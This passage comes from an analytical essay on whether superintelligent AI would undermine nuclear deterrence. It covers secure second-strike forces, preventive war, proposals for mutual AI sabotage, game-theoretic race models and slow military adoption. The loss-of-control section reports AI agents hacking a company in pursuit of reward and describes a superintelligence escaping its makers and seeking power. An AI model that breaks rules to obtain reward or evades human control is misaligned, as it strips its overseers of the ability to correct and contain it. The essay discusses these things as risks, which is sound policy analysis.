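Edward Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, offers a more general reason to doubt that AI will expose hidden forces. Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that computers cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. Armed forces have often expected otherwise. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin's 2025 review of the book, quotes a 1996 prediction by the head of the US Air Force that by the end of the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and the nuclear powers still rely on submarines and trucks that they expect to stay hidden.

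One of Geist's reasons is that data may be wrong, sometimes because an enemy has falsified it. Analysts then need a theory about which reports to ignore, and they can't derive one from the reports alone. If a satellite shows ten trucks leaving a garrison and an intercepted message mentions six, an analyst has to decide whether four trucks are dummies or the message is a plant. More reports may help, but the enemy may have planted those too.

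The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose the attacker's sensors pick up 40 trucks, each of which might be a launcher or a dummy. If the attacker can judge each truck separately, it has to make 40 judgments. But two trucks may have swapped places in a tunnel, so evidence about one affects how the attacker should interpret evidence about the other. In the worst case, the attacker has to compare whole combinations, and 40 trucks produce 2⁴⁰ of them, or about a trillion. Ten more trucks multiply that number by about a thousand, which would cancel the benefit of a computer a thousand times faster.

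Lin points out that this applies to the worst possible battlefield, and the ones commanders face may be much easier. Programs can also look for an answer close to the best one, which often takes far less computing. Approximate answers are less useful for a disarming strike than for ordinary war, because a general hunting tanks can accept a few misses but an attacker hunting submarines can't. Even so, complexity theory can't establish that any particular fleet is safe, because finding it might be one of the easy cases. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist on this point.

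Geist's argument about deception seems stronger. A defender knows its own launchers and submarines far better than the attacker does. According to Lin, the defender can therefore simulate an attacker and test countermeasures against the simulation, while the real attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. AI would speed up this work considerably. The defender can use a program that distinguishes real launchers from dummies to test new dummy designs, and keep changing a design until the program makes mistakes.

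Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the results as "fog-of-war machines" that combine faked images, false radio signals, objects shaped to confuse image-recognition software, and corrupted data. It reports Geist's conclusion that the techniques most likely to find submarines are also among the best for hiding them. Winter-Levy gives a similar example from missile defence, where a country that knew its rival was watching could stage misleading missile tests to spoil the rival's AI training data.

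But the defender has to guess as well, since it can only practise against sensors it knows about. A dummy truck that looks perfect in photographs may have the wrong weight or give off the wrong heat. If superintelligent AI invented a way to measure something the defender had never thought to disguise, practice against older sensors would be worth little. Geist's theory therefore works best when both sides roughly understand what is detectable and neither has made a secret discovery.

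Successful deception would also weaken deterrence in one way, because deterrence requires each side to understand the other's threats and believe its promises of restraint. If AI produces many false signals, a government may find it harder to show that it is moving its launchers for safety and not preparing to fire them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with the fears of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and argues that AI's effect will not be uniform. Geist himself thinks AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

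### Whether a leader would trust the system

Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt it, or might believe it but not be sure enough to attack. Winter-Levy adds that acting on the claim would mean firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. He also says leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like, but a much vaguer idea of what losing a race for advanced AI would mean.

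Research on how people use automated advice makes this less comforting. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to mention and followed its bad advice even when their training and other fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz thinks such overconfidence is most likely early in a technology's life, before users have learned its limits, and that it could make leaders take more risks in a crisis.

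Unless the crisis was moving very fast, a president deciding whether to start a nuclear war would have much more time and many more advisers than a volunteer watching a screen. But years of excellent AI advice on smaller matters could weaken the habit of doubt that Lalwani's argument relies on.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on how certain a leader would need to be. Most academics, he says, hold that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's nuclear weapons achieves little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, even an imperfect ability to destroy a rival's forces has some value, because it makes threats to escalate more believable.

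The academic view is most convincing when the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader who was sure the enemy was about to fire would instead weigh the risks of striking against the much worse prospect of absorbing a full attack. A 54 per cent chance of destroying all 12 submarines would be far too low to justify starting a war in peacetime, but it might look attractive to a leader who thought all 12 were about to launch. Deterrence could therefore survive for decades in ordinary times and still be fragile in a crisis.

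Horowitz argues that much depends on how confident governments are in their forces. A state that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to take risks such as handing early warning over to an algorithm or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, while one that fears a disarming attack has more. He cites the caution of American officials and Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones, and suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be most tempted.

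If Horowitz is right, secure forces encourage caution, which reduces the risk of accidents. But exaggerated claims about AI might frighten a government into dangerous automation even if nobody could find its submarines. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this. He also discusses AI built for particular tasks and leaves AGI aside, so his article supports the general importance of secure forces more than any prediction about superintelligence.

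### Deterrence as a way to buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, takes a position between this view and the expectation of American dominance. It accepts that superintelligence could put one country years or even centuries ahead in military technology, but doubts that the leader could ever be confident enough to attack a well-prepared rival. Nuclear weapons therefore give the rival time, and what happens to it depends on what it can do in that time.

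The essay uses a counterfactual to illustrate why pace matters. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, missiles improved gradually, and the Soviet Union had time to diversify its forces.

China has its own AI industry, so it could use the time to automate its factories, give its leaders AI advisers to counter American persuasion, and keep inventing ways to retaliate. Each improvement would make the outcome of an American strike more uncertain, which would give China time for the next one. The essay concludes that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, even if it reached AGI first.

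Russia has far more warheads but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. The United States and China might fill their territory with self-replicating factories while the Russian economy became irrelevant. Russia could then collapse politically without a military defeat, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome, because they have fewer warheads to intercept and depend more on foreign trade. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

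North Korea is also the best evidence against this part of the essay. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea have a combined economic advantage of about a thousandfold over North Korea, yet they can rarely make its leaders give way on anything those leaders care about. Economic decline may bring down a nuclear-armed government, as it helped to do in the Soviet Union, but such a government can also remain poor and secure for decades. Russia might also keep its access to advanced AI. China could supply models and computing power, as the essay acknowledges, and Russia could run models that anyone can download, though it would need enough chips to use them on a large scale.

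Deterrence also works only on a leader who cares about the damage, so twelve surviving submarines wouldn't deter an attacker that regarded its own cities as expendable. A commenter on the essay argues that an AI system could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because copies could rebuild from backups. Its author agrees that such an actor would be willing to strike with a much smaller advantage, and also fears that governments whose economies no longer needed human workers might become more careless with their citizens' lives.

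### What supporters of this view concede

Even if second-strike forces survived, the measures used to protect them could create new dangers. Winter-Levy expects governments to respond to AI with more warheads, more decoys and more dispersed launchers, at great expense and with growing mutual distrust. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often. Officers with their own authority to launch can retaliate after an attack kills their leaders, but they can also start a war by mistake.

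Winter-Levy's largest concession is that the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new military advantages faster than its rivals can adapt. If the leader needs *f* months to field a new capability, and a rival needs *d* months to notice the work and then *a* months to adapt, the rival is exposed for *d* + *a* − *f* months. If the result is negative, the rival is ready first.

Suppose the leader starts building a large network of undersea sensors that takes 48 months to complete. The rival sees it at once and needs 24 months to respond, so it is ready two years before the network is finished. Suppose instead that the leader's AI becomes much better at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted messages that the leader's intelligence agencies already collect. The leader puts the new system to use in three months, while the rival takes a year to find out and another year to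 respond. The rival is therefore exposed for 21 months.

Winter-Levy raises the second possibility himself, and says that better analysis of existing data might be almost invisible from outside. This is the hardest case for his position, because it would also be a shared breakthrough, and the rival wouldn't know that it needed new countermeasures. The rival would have to rely on precautions it had already taken, such as putting dummies on the road and dispersing its forces widely.

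Horowitz also concedes that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and the speed and endurance of weapons all advanced faster than most experts expect. His doubts about tracking hidden forces assume fairly ordinary progress in these areas. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average respondent thought AI would need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself. That survey predates today's large language models and is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve in the 2030s.

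Lalwani says a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, could substantially change the calculation about nuclear deterrence, and that governments should prepare for it even if they think it unlikely. Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain, because armed forces would still have to test the new systems and rewrite their plans, and political leaders would still have to decide that the risk was worth taking. He thinks these steps would take longer than the technical breakthrough, but that nobody can know how much longer.

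## The case that the danger comes earlier, from sabotage and preventive attack

A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent would have the strongest reason to act before then, while the deterrent still worked. This makes the years before superintelligence dangerous even if Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right that deterrence would survive, because governments act on what they expect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND, considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race to build it.

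### Why a state might attack before it is overtaken

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should usually prefer a settlement that gives each side about what it would get by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, describes one reason they can fail to reach one. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Robert Powell later argued that it is worst when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

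Suppose a rising state and a declining state share a benefit worth 10 units a year for ten years, or 100 in all. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, the winner would take everything, and the declining state would lose 10 units by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, and a war over the remaining 90 units would be worth 9 − 10 = −1. The rising state could offer the whole first year's benefit to avoid war, but that is only 10 units and its promises about later years are worthless, so the declining state does better by attacking now.

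A slower decline makes a deal possible. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by only five percentage points a year, a war next year would still be worth 30.5 units to it (45 per cent of 90, minus 10). It could count on getting at least that much later, because its threat to fight would still be believable. Adding the first year's 10 units gives 40.5, slightly more than it would gain by attacking at once.

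Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making it so destructive. If retaliation raised the attacker's losses from 10 to 60, attacking now would be worth −10, and the declining state would do better to accept its decline. But that applies only to war, so a government that could stop its rival with smaller losses, for instance by using a computer virus, would still have a reason to try.

Superintelligence fits this pattern closely because people who expect it to be decisive expect the shift in power to be enormous and fast. Promises would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The declining state in the example acts entirely on a forecast, before it has lost anything. A government could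 likewise attack over superintelligence before anyone had built a weapon with it, or even if nobody ever would.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It also gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and his co-authors think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

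They also see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese security analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. If that assumption is wrong, the danger is smaller for now, because a government won't go to war to prevent something it doesn't expect. But its view could change quickly after a dramatic demonstration, and it would then have little time to consider responses short of an attack.

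### What mutual assured AI malfunction proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. MAIM is partly a forecast that frightened governments will sabotage each other's AI projects, and partly advice on how to keep the sabotage from becoming a war. In a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask American readers to imagine that China had the lead and its AI was about to start improving itself. They expect that Washington would treat this as a national security emergency, and that other governments would react the same way to an American lead.

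Hendrycks and Khoja begin with what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. They don't claim to know that this would happen, but they think no government could base its security on hoping it won't.

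The other main premise is that rivals can stop a leading project. Training the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and say powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could improve its security, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on research.

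*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly forceful measures a government could take against a rival's AI project. The government would first use espionage to learn what its rival is doing and what to target. Next comes covert sabotage. Hackers or bribed insiders might tamper with training data so that the finished system performs badly for no apparent reason. The government could then turn to open cyberattacks, such as disabling a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplies it. If these failed, it could bomb the data centres and, as a last resort, threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, summarises the prediction as cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

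The stabilising measures are supposed to keep governments on the lower rungs. States would tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, and keep discussing those thresholds as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested a coming dash to superintelligence. Later they would let others check what the data centres were doing, using devices that confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections. The simplest version needs no treaty, since governments already spy and hack.

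MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on threats to wreck a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterward. Wildeford and Delaney object that victims of sabotage often can't tell who did it and that retaliation would be unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that neither problem matters much, because repeated failed training runs hold a company back whether or not it knows who caused them. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to negotiate something more stable.

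### Hidden progress and unclear red lines

MAIM can't work unless governments know roughly how far their rivals have got. Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is that AI progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its computers are being used to serve customers or to develop more advanced AI, and a sudden improvement in methods might not require a new building.

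Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion, and that spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it had and 10 per cent if it hadn't. Only about 32 per cent of alarms would then be genuine, so a government that bombed a data centre after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

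Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would be guessing about each other in any case, and that MAIM at least recommends inspections. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects calm without MAIM, though it is less reassuring about the regime's early years, when governments would have adopted the threats but not yet agreed to inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect states to accept verification only under pressure from the threats.

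Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Its main threshold is the start of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. But automation could increase gradually. If AI did 60 per cent of a company's research one year, 80 per cent the next and 95 per cent the year after, there would be no particular day on which the company crossed the threshold, and it could always point to a few people who still approved decisions.

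AI progress could be too fast for the threshold to be useful, even if everyone could see it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about loss of control, published one of the more sympathetic critiques of MAIM, David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*. The paper starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both that proposal and MAIM depend on outsiders being able to detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time. Abecassis, who doesn't speak for the whole institute, thinks recursive AI improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond.

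Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, inspections would make it possible to enforce an earlier threshold. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

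The comparison is only partly convincing. An attacker chooses to cause a blackout, which is sudden and obvious to everyone, whereas a company could drift into a recursion through a series of ordinary business decisions. Vague limits are more dangerous when a rival may cross them without meaning to. Hendrycks and Khoja would use early, mild sabotage as a warning in such cases. This could work if the victim recognised the warning, but not if the sabotage were covert and passed for a technical fault.

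### Whether sabotage would deter or only delay

In a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis similarly doubts that an attack would harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

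Suppose a successful project would be worth 100 to a state and would cost 10 to attempt, and that sabotage stops it with probability *q*. If sabotage does no other harm, attempting the project is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10, which is positive if *q* is below 90 per cent. If successful sabotage also did 50 units of other damage, the project would be worthwhile only if *q* were below 60 per cent. Threats against power stations or trade would therefore deter more effectively than tampering with training runs, but they would be closer to war.

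Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. It might also choose a safer way of developing AI if rivals reserved their worst threats for recursion. If it fortified its data centres and rejected inspections, its intentions would be obvious. These effects might slow a race and provide warning, but they fall well short of stopping a government that thinks its survival depends on winning.

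Delaying a rival can also create a new danger by changing who is ahead. If China were seven months behind, as Pimpale estimates, and its sabotage set American companies back a year, China would be five months ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China that China had before. Repeated attacks might hold both countries back for years, which is roughly what MAIM's supporters want, but only if neither side lost patience and turned to greater violence.

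### Whether strikes would start a war

Rehman and his co-authors warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and a threat to disrupt it preserves the balance of power. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

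Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, and neither could be sure how the other would respond to missile strikes on its most valuable industrial sites. An attack on data centres might also look like the start of a larger campaign, especially if it disabled power or communications that the armed forces used. Rendall and colleagues add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where an AI race could turn an existing dispute into a war.

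Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' systems or stealing them. They argue that MAIM makes this less likely because it gives such a state other options. Their argument is plausible for a country with good hackers and spies. But they also expect sabotage to become more accepted internationally as officials grasp the stakes, and that would make it easier to justify an attack made in error.

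Two papers by RAND critics offer alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, both to deter conflict and to protect technological progress.

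Making AI projects resilient is close to the opposite of MAIM, which needs them to stay vulnerable. A resilient AI industry would give an attacker less to gain from a strike, as a nuclear force that is hard to destroy does. But if the leader's projects were safe from sabotage and the rival still believed that superintelligence would end its independence, the rival would have to choose between submission and a much larger war. Resilience therefore works best if the rival is also confident that it would survive the leader's success.

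### The Suicide Region

The finance scholar David Tan gives a bleaker account of the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). He uses a game-theoretic model to examine why fear of catastrophe restrains nuclear powers but might not restrain countries that are building AGI. In the model, moving first means deploying an AGI system before the rival does, and sabotage isn't an option.

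In the nuclear case, suppose attacking costs *I*, retaliation would do damage *D*, the chance of disarming the rival is *π*, and victory is worth *V*. The attack has an expected value of *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. Waiting preserves the peace, which counts as zero. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

The threat of damage from retaliation acts as a brake, because a larger *D* means that only a larger prize could justify an attack.

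In the AI race, *π* is the chance that a deployed system stays under control, and *D* is the damage if it doesn't. A state that deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, as before. But Tan assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy instead. The waiting state then gets no prize and still suffers the damage if the rival's system goes wrong, so it expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected damage is the same either way, so it cancels out, leaving a threshold of only *I*/*π*.

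The table uses *I* = 1 and *D* = 100.

| Chance of success (*π*) | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to justify deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If *D* rose to 1,000, the nuclear threshold at *π* = 0.5 would rise to 1,002, but the AGI threshold would stay at 2. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state whose prize falls within it expects to lose by deploying AGI, but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

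In the nuclear column, fear of retaliation is a very strong restraint when an attacker has an even chance of disarming its rival, and almost none when the chance is 99 per cent. So if superintelligence did make disarming strikes reliable, that fear would restrain nuclear powers little more than fear of losing control restrains the competitors in Tan's AI race.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state waits. He defends this assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which states choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

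A small change shows how much depends on this. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits, and let waiting be worth zero if the rival holds back. The threshold becomes

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

This becomes Tan's AGI formula at *r* = 1 and his nuclear formula at *r* = 0. With *π* = 0.5, a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 52. Fear of catastrophe therefore starts to restrain a government once it thinks its decision might affect whether the catastrophe happens. This is also the strongest argument for MAIM in Tan's model, since a believable threat of sabotage would reduce *r*, though the sabotage would carry risks that the model leaves out.

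Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser kept a quarter of the benefits, the AGI threshold at *π* = 0.5 would double to 4, and if the two sides shared them equally, neither would have any reason to rush. He suggests a treaty to share the gains. A surviving nuclear deterrent would have a similar effect, because the losing state could still protect its independence.

Tan also finds that if each country believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, a greater danger makes both more eager to deploy. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 50 per cent. With *D* = 100, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it believes deploying reduces the chance of disaster. He expects inspections to calm the early race but to cause a sprint near the end, when a lagging state learns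 that its rival is about to succeed. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on transparency to keep the peace at that point.

### When a moratorium would suit both states

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a loss of control subtracts *C* from both states' payoffs. *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, so if *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing.

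A state that pauses and still wins is certain to control its system. One that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is (*σ*). For equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e⁻ᴮ) / (2 × 0.15) − 1

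where *B* = 0.15/*σ*. Pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(eᴮ − 1) / (2 × 0.15) − 1

The table gives the thresholds for the three combinations of *W* and *σ* that Roussel and colleagues examine.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
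| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a loss of control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. A leader who really believed that losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put *C* well above 9.

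An unequal race is harder to stop. If *W* and *σ* were as in the first row, and the leader had an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states made the same choice, the leader would pause whatever its rival did once *C* exceeded about 1.4. The laggard would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6, because the leader's pause would give the laggard its best chance to catch up.

The risk of catastrophe restrains these states because, unlike in Tan's model, a state that waits can still affect the outcome. In the first row, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and of winning safely. The model's "pause" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Even when both states pause, one eventually gets superintelligence and dominates the other. An actual moratorium would have to keep both states from getting superintelligence,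 and would need inspectors who could catch cheating.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about loss of control. They cite expert warnings, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend in official opinion is less clear than they suggest. They admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's summary of the race, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a *W* close to 1.

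### If the winner cannot control its system

All these calculations treat losing control of AI as a risk to weigh against the power it would bring, but losing control could also mean that no state gains that power. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI that escaped its makers might itself end up at the top of the international order. In that case, a forecast that the leader in AI will dominate the 2030s could be wrong about who benefits, even if it is right about the technology.

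They think racing makes this more likely because building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely. A race leaves less time to learn how to control the technology, moves money and talent away from that work, and discourages American and Chinese researchers from sharing their findings. The more countries and companies take part, the more likely the least cautious one is to deploy first.

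The evidence that AI might escape control is incomplete but no longer purely theoretical. Rendall and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026 as examples of AI knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. None of this shows that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and they quote a 2023 review of the evidence that found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

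Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety, while one in a close race can't. A country seven months ahead, for example, could pause for six and still be ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leading country wants to slow down and no rival attacks during the pause. They see little sign that the Trump administration regards control as a priority. The leading country might also not know how large its lead was, which would make it reluctant to slow down.

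Fear of losing control of a superintelligence weakens the motive to race to build one, since a state would gain little from a system it couldn't control. But it doesn't weaken the motive to sabotage other states' projects. It may even give friendly governments that motive, because a state that could guarantee its own good behaviour still couldn't guarantee its AI's. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even allies would be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Britain, for example, might trust the US government completely and still want to stop an American project that it thought the US government couldn't control.

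## The case that AI will change military power slowly

Sceptics of rapid military change think AI will probably take a long time to alter the balance of forces. An armed force that wants to use a new technology has to buy it, test it, connect it to older equipment, train people and change how it fights, and much of this work stays slow however capable the technology is. This argument can hold even if AI could eventually help find submarines or improve missile defence. If the delay were likely to last decades, a government would have little reason to bomb a rival's AI data centres.

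### Why a capability is not yet power

The best-known version of this argument is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound but gradual effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that a technology has to pass through four stages to affect society, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them.

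A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but they won't necessarily use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The gap between access and use is smaller at the US Defense Department. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) writes that it has given three million military and civilian staff access to large language models, and that over a million have used them. That is quick for the Pentagon, but trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a headquarters around one.

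In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his time as an Army aviation officer to show how long even small changes take. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013, spent four years on research, ran a pilot in 2017, made the test official in 2022 and replaced it in 2025. If AI had done the research instantly, the Army would still have needed eight years for the rest. Steckler lists eight kinds of barrier to military AI. Better AI helps most with technical problems and less with the other seven: culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight.

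For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would transform the world quickly. An AI system that redesigned itself would still face obstacles outside its own design. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* forecasters at AI Futures Project, disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. Evidence about how people and organisations use new models can settle this disagreement, but the models' capabilities alone can't, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

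Political scientists make a similar case about armed forces. Jeffrey Ding argues that military advantage depends on spreading a technology, and he calls the assumption that inventing it is enough the "innovation fallacy". In Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use the technology at scale. Aircraft carriers fit both ideas. Scharre recalls that Britain innovated with them first, but put its air force in charge of naval aviation and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War. A head start in AI could disappear in the same way. If the leader gets a new system a year before its rival but takes six years to absorb it, and the rival takes four, the rival is ready a year earlier.

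It's less clear that this history applies to superintelligence. Scharre cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the two sides' military technology was, on average, less than three years apart. Skill matters a great deal when equipment is that similar, but those wars can't show how much it would matter across the 20- or 30-year gap that Aschenbrenner imagines.

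### What intelligence and speed can achieve in battle

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that even an armed force that had fully absorbed AGI would face limits, partly because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin, an attacker that must commit itself in advance will meet the defenders half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which could have ended in disaster for Germany if French and British generals had realised sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. An AGI might have identified the plan as the best available, but the plan would still have been risky.

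This argument fails if the attacker can see which pass the defender has occupied. Superintelligent AI might gain more from better sensors and intercepted messages than from outguessing generals, so unpredictability protects a defender only if it can also keep secrets.

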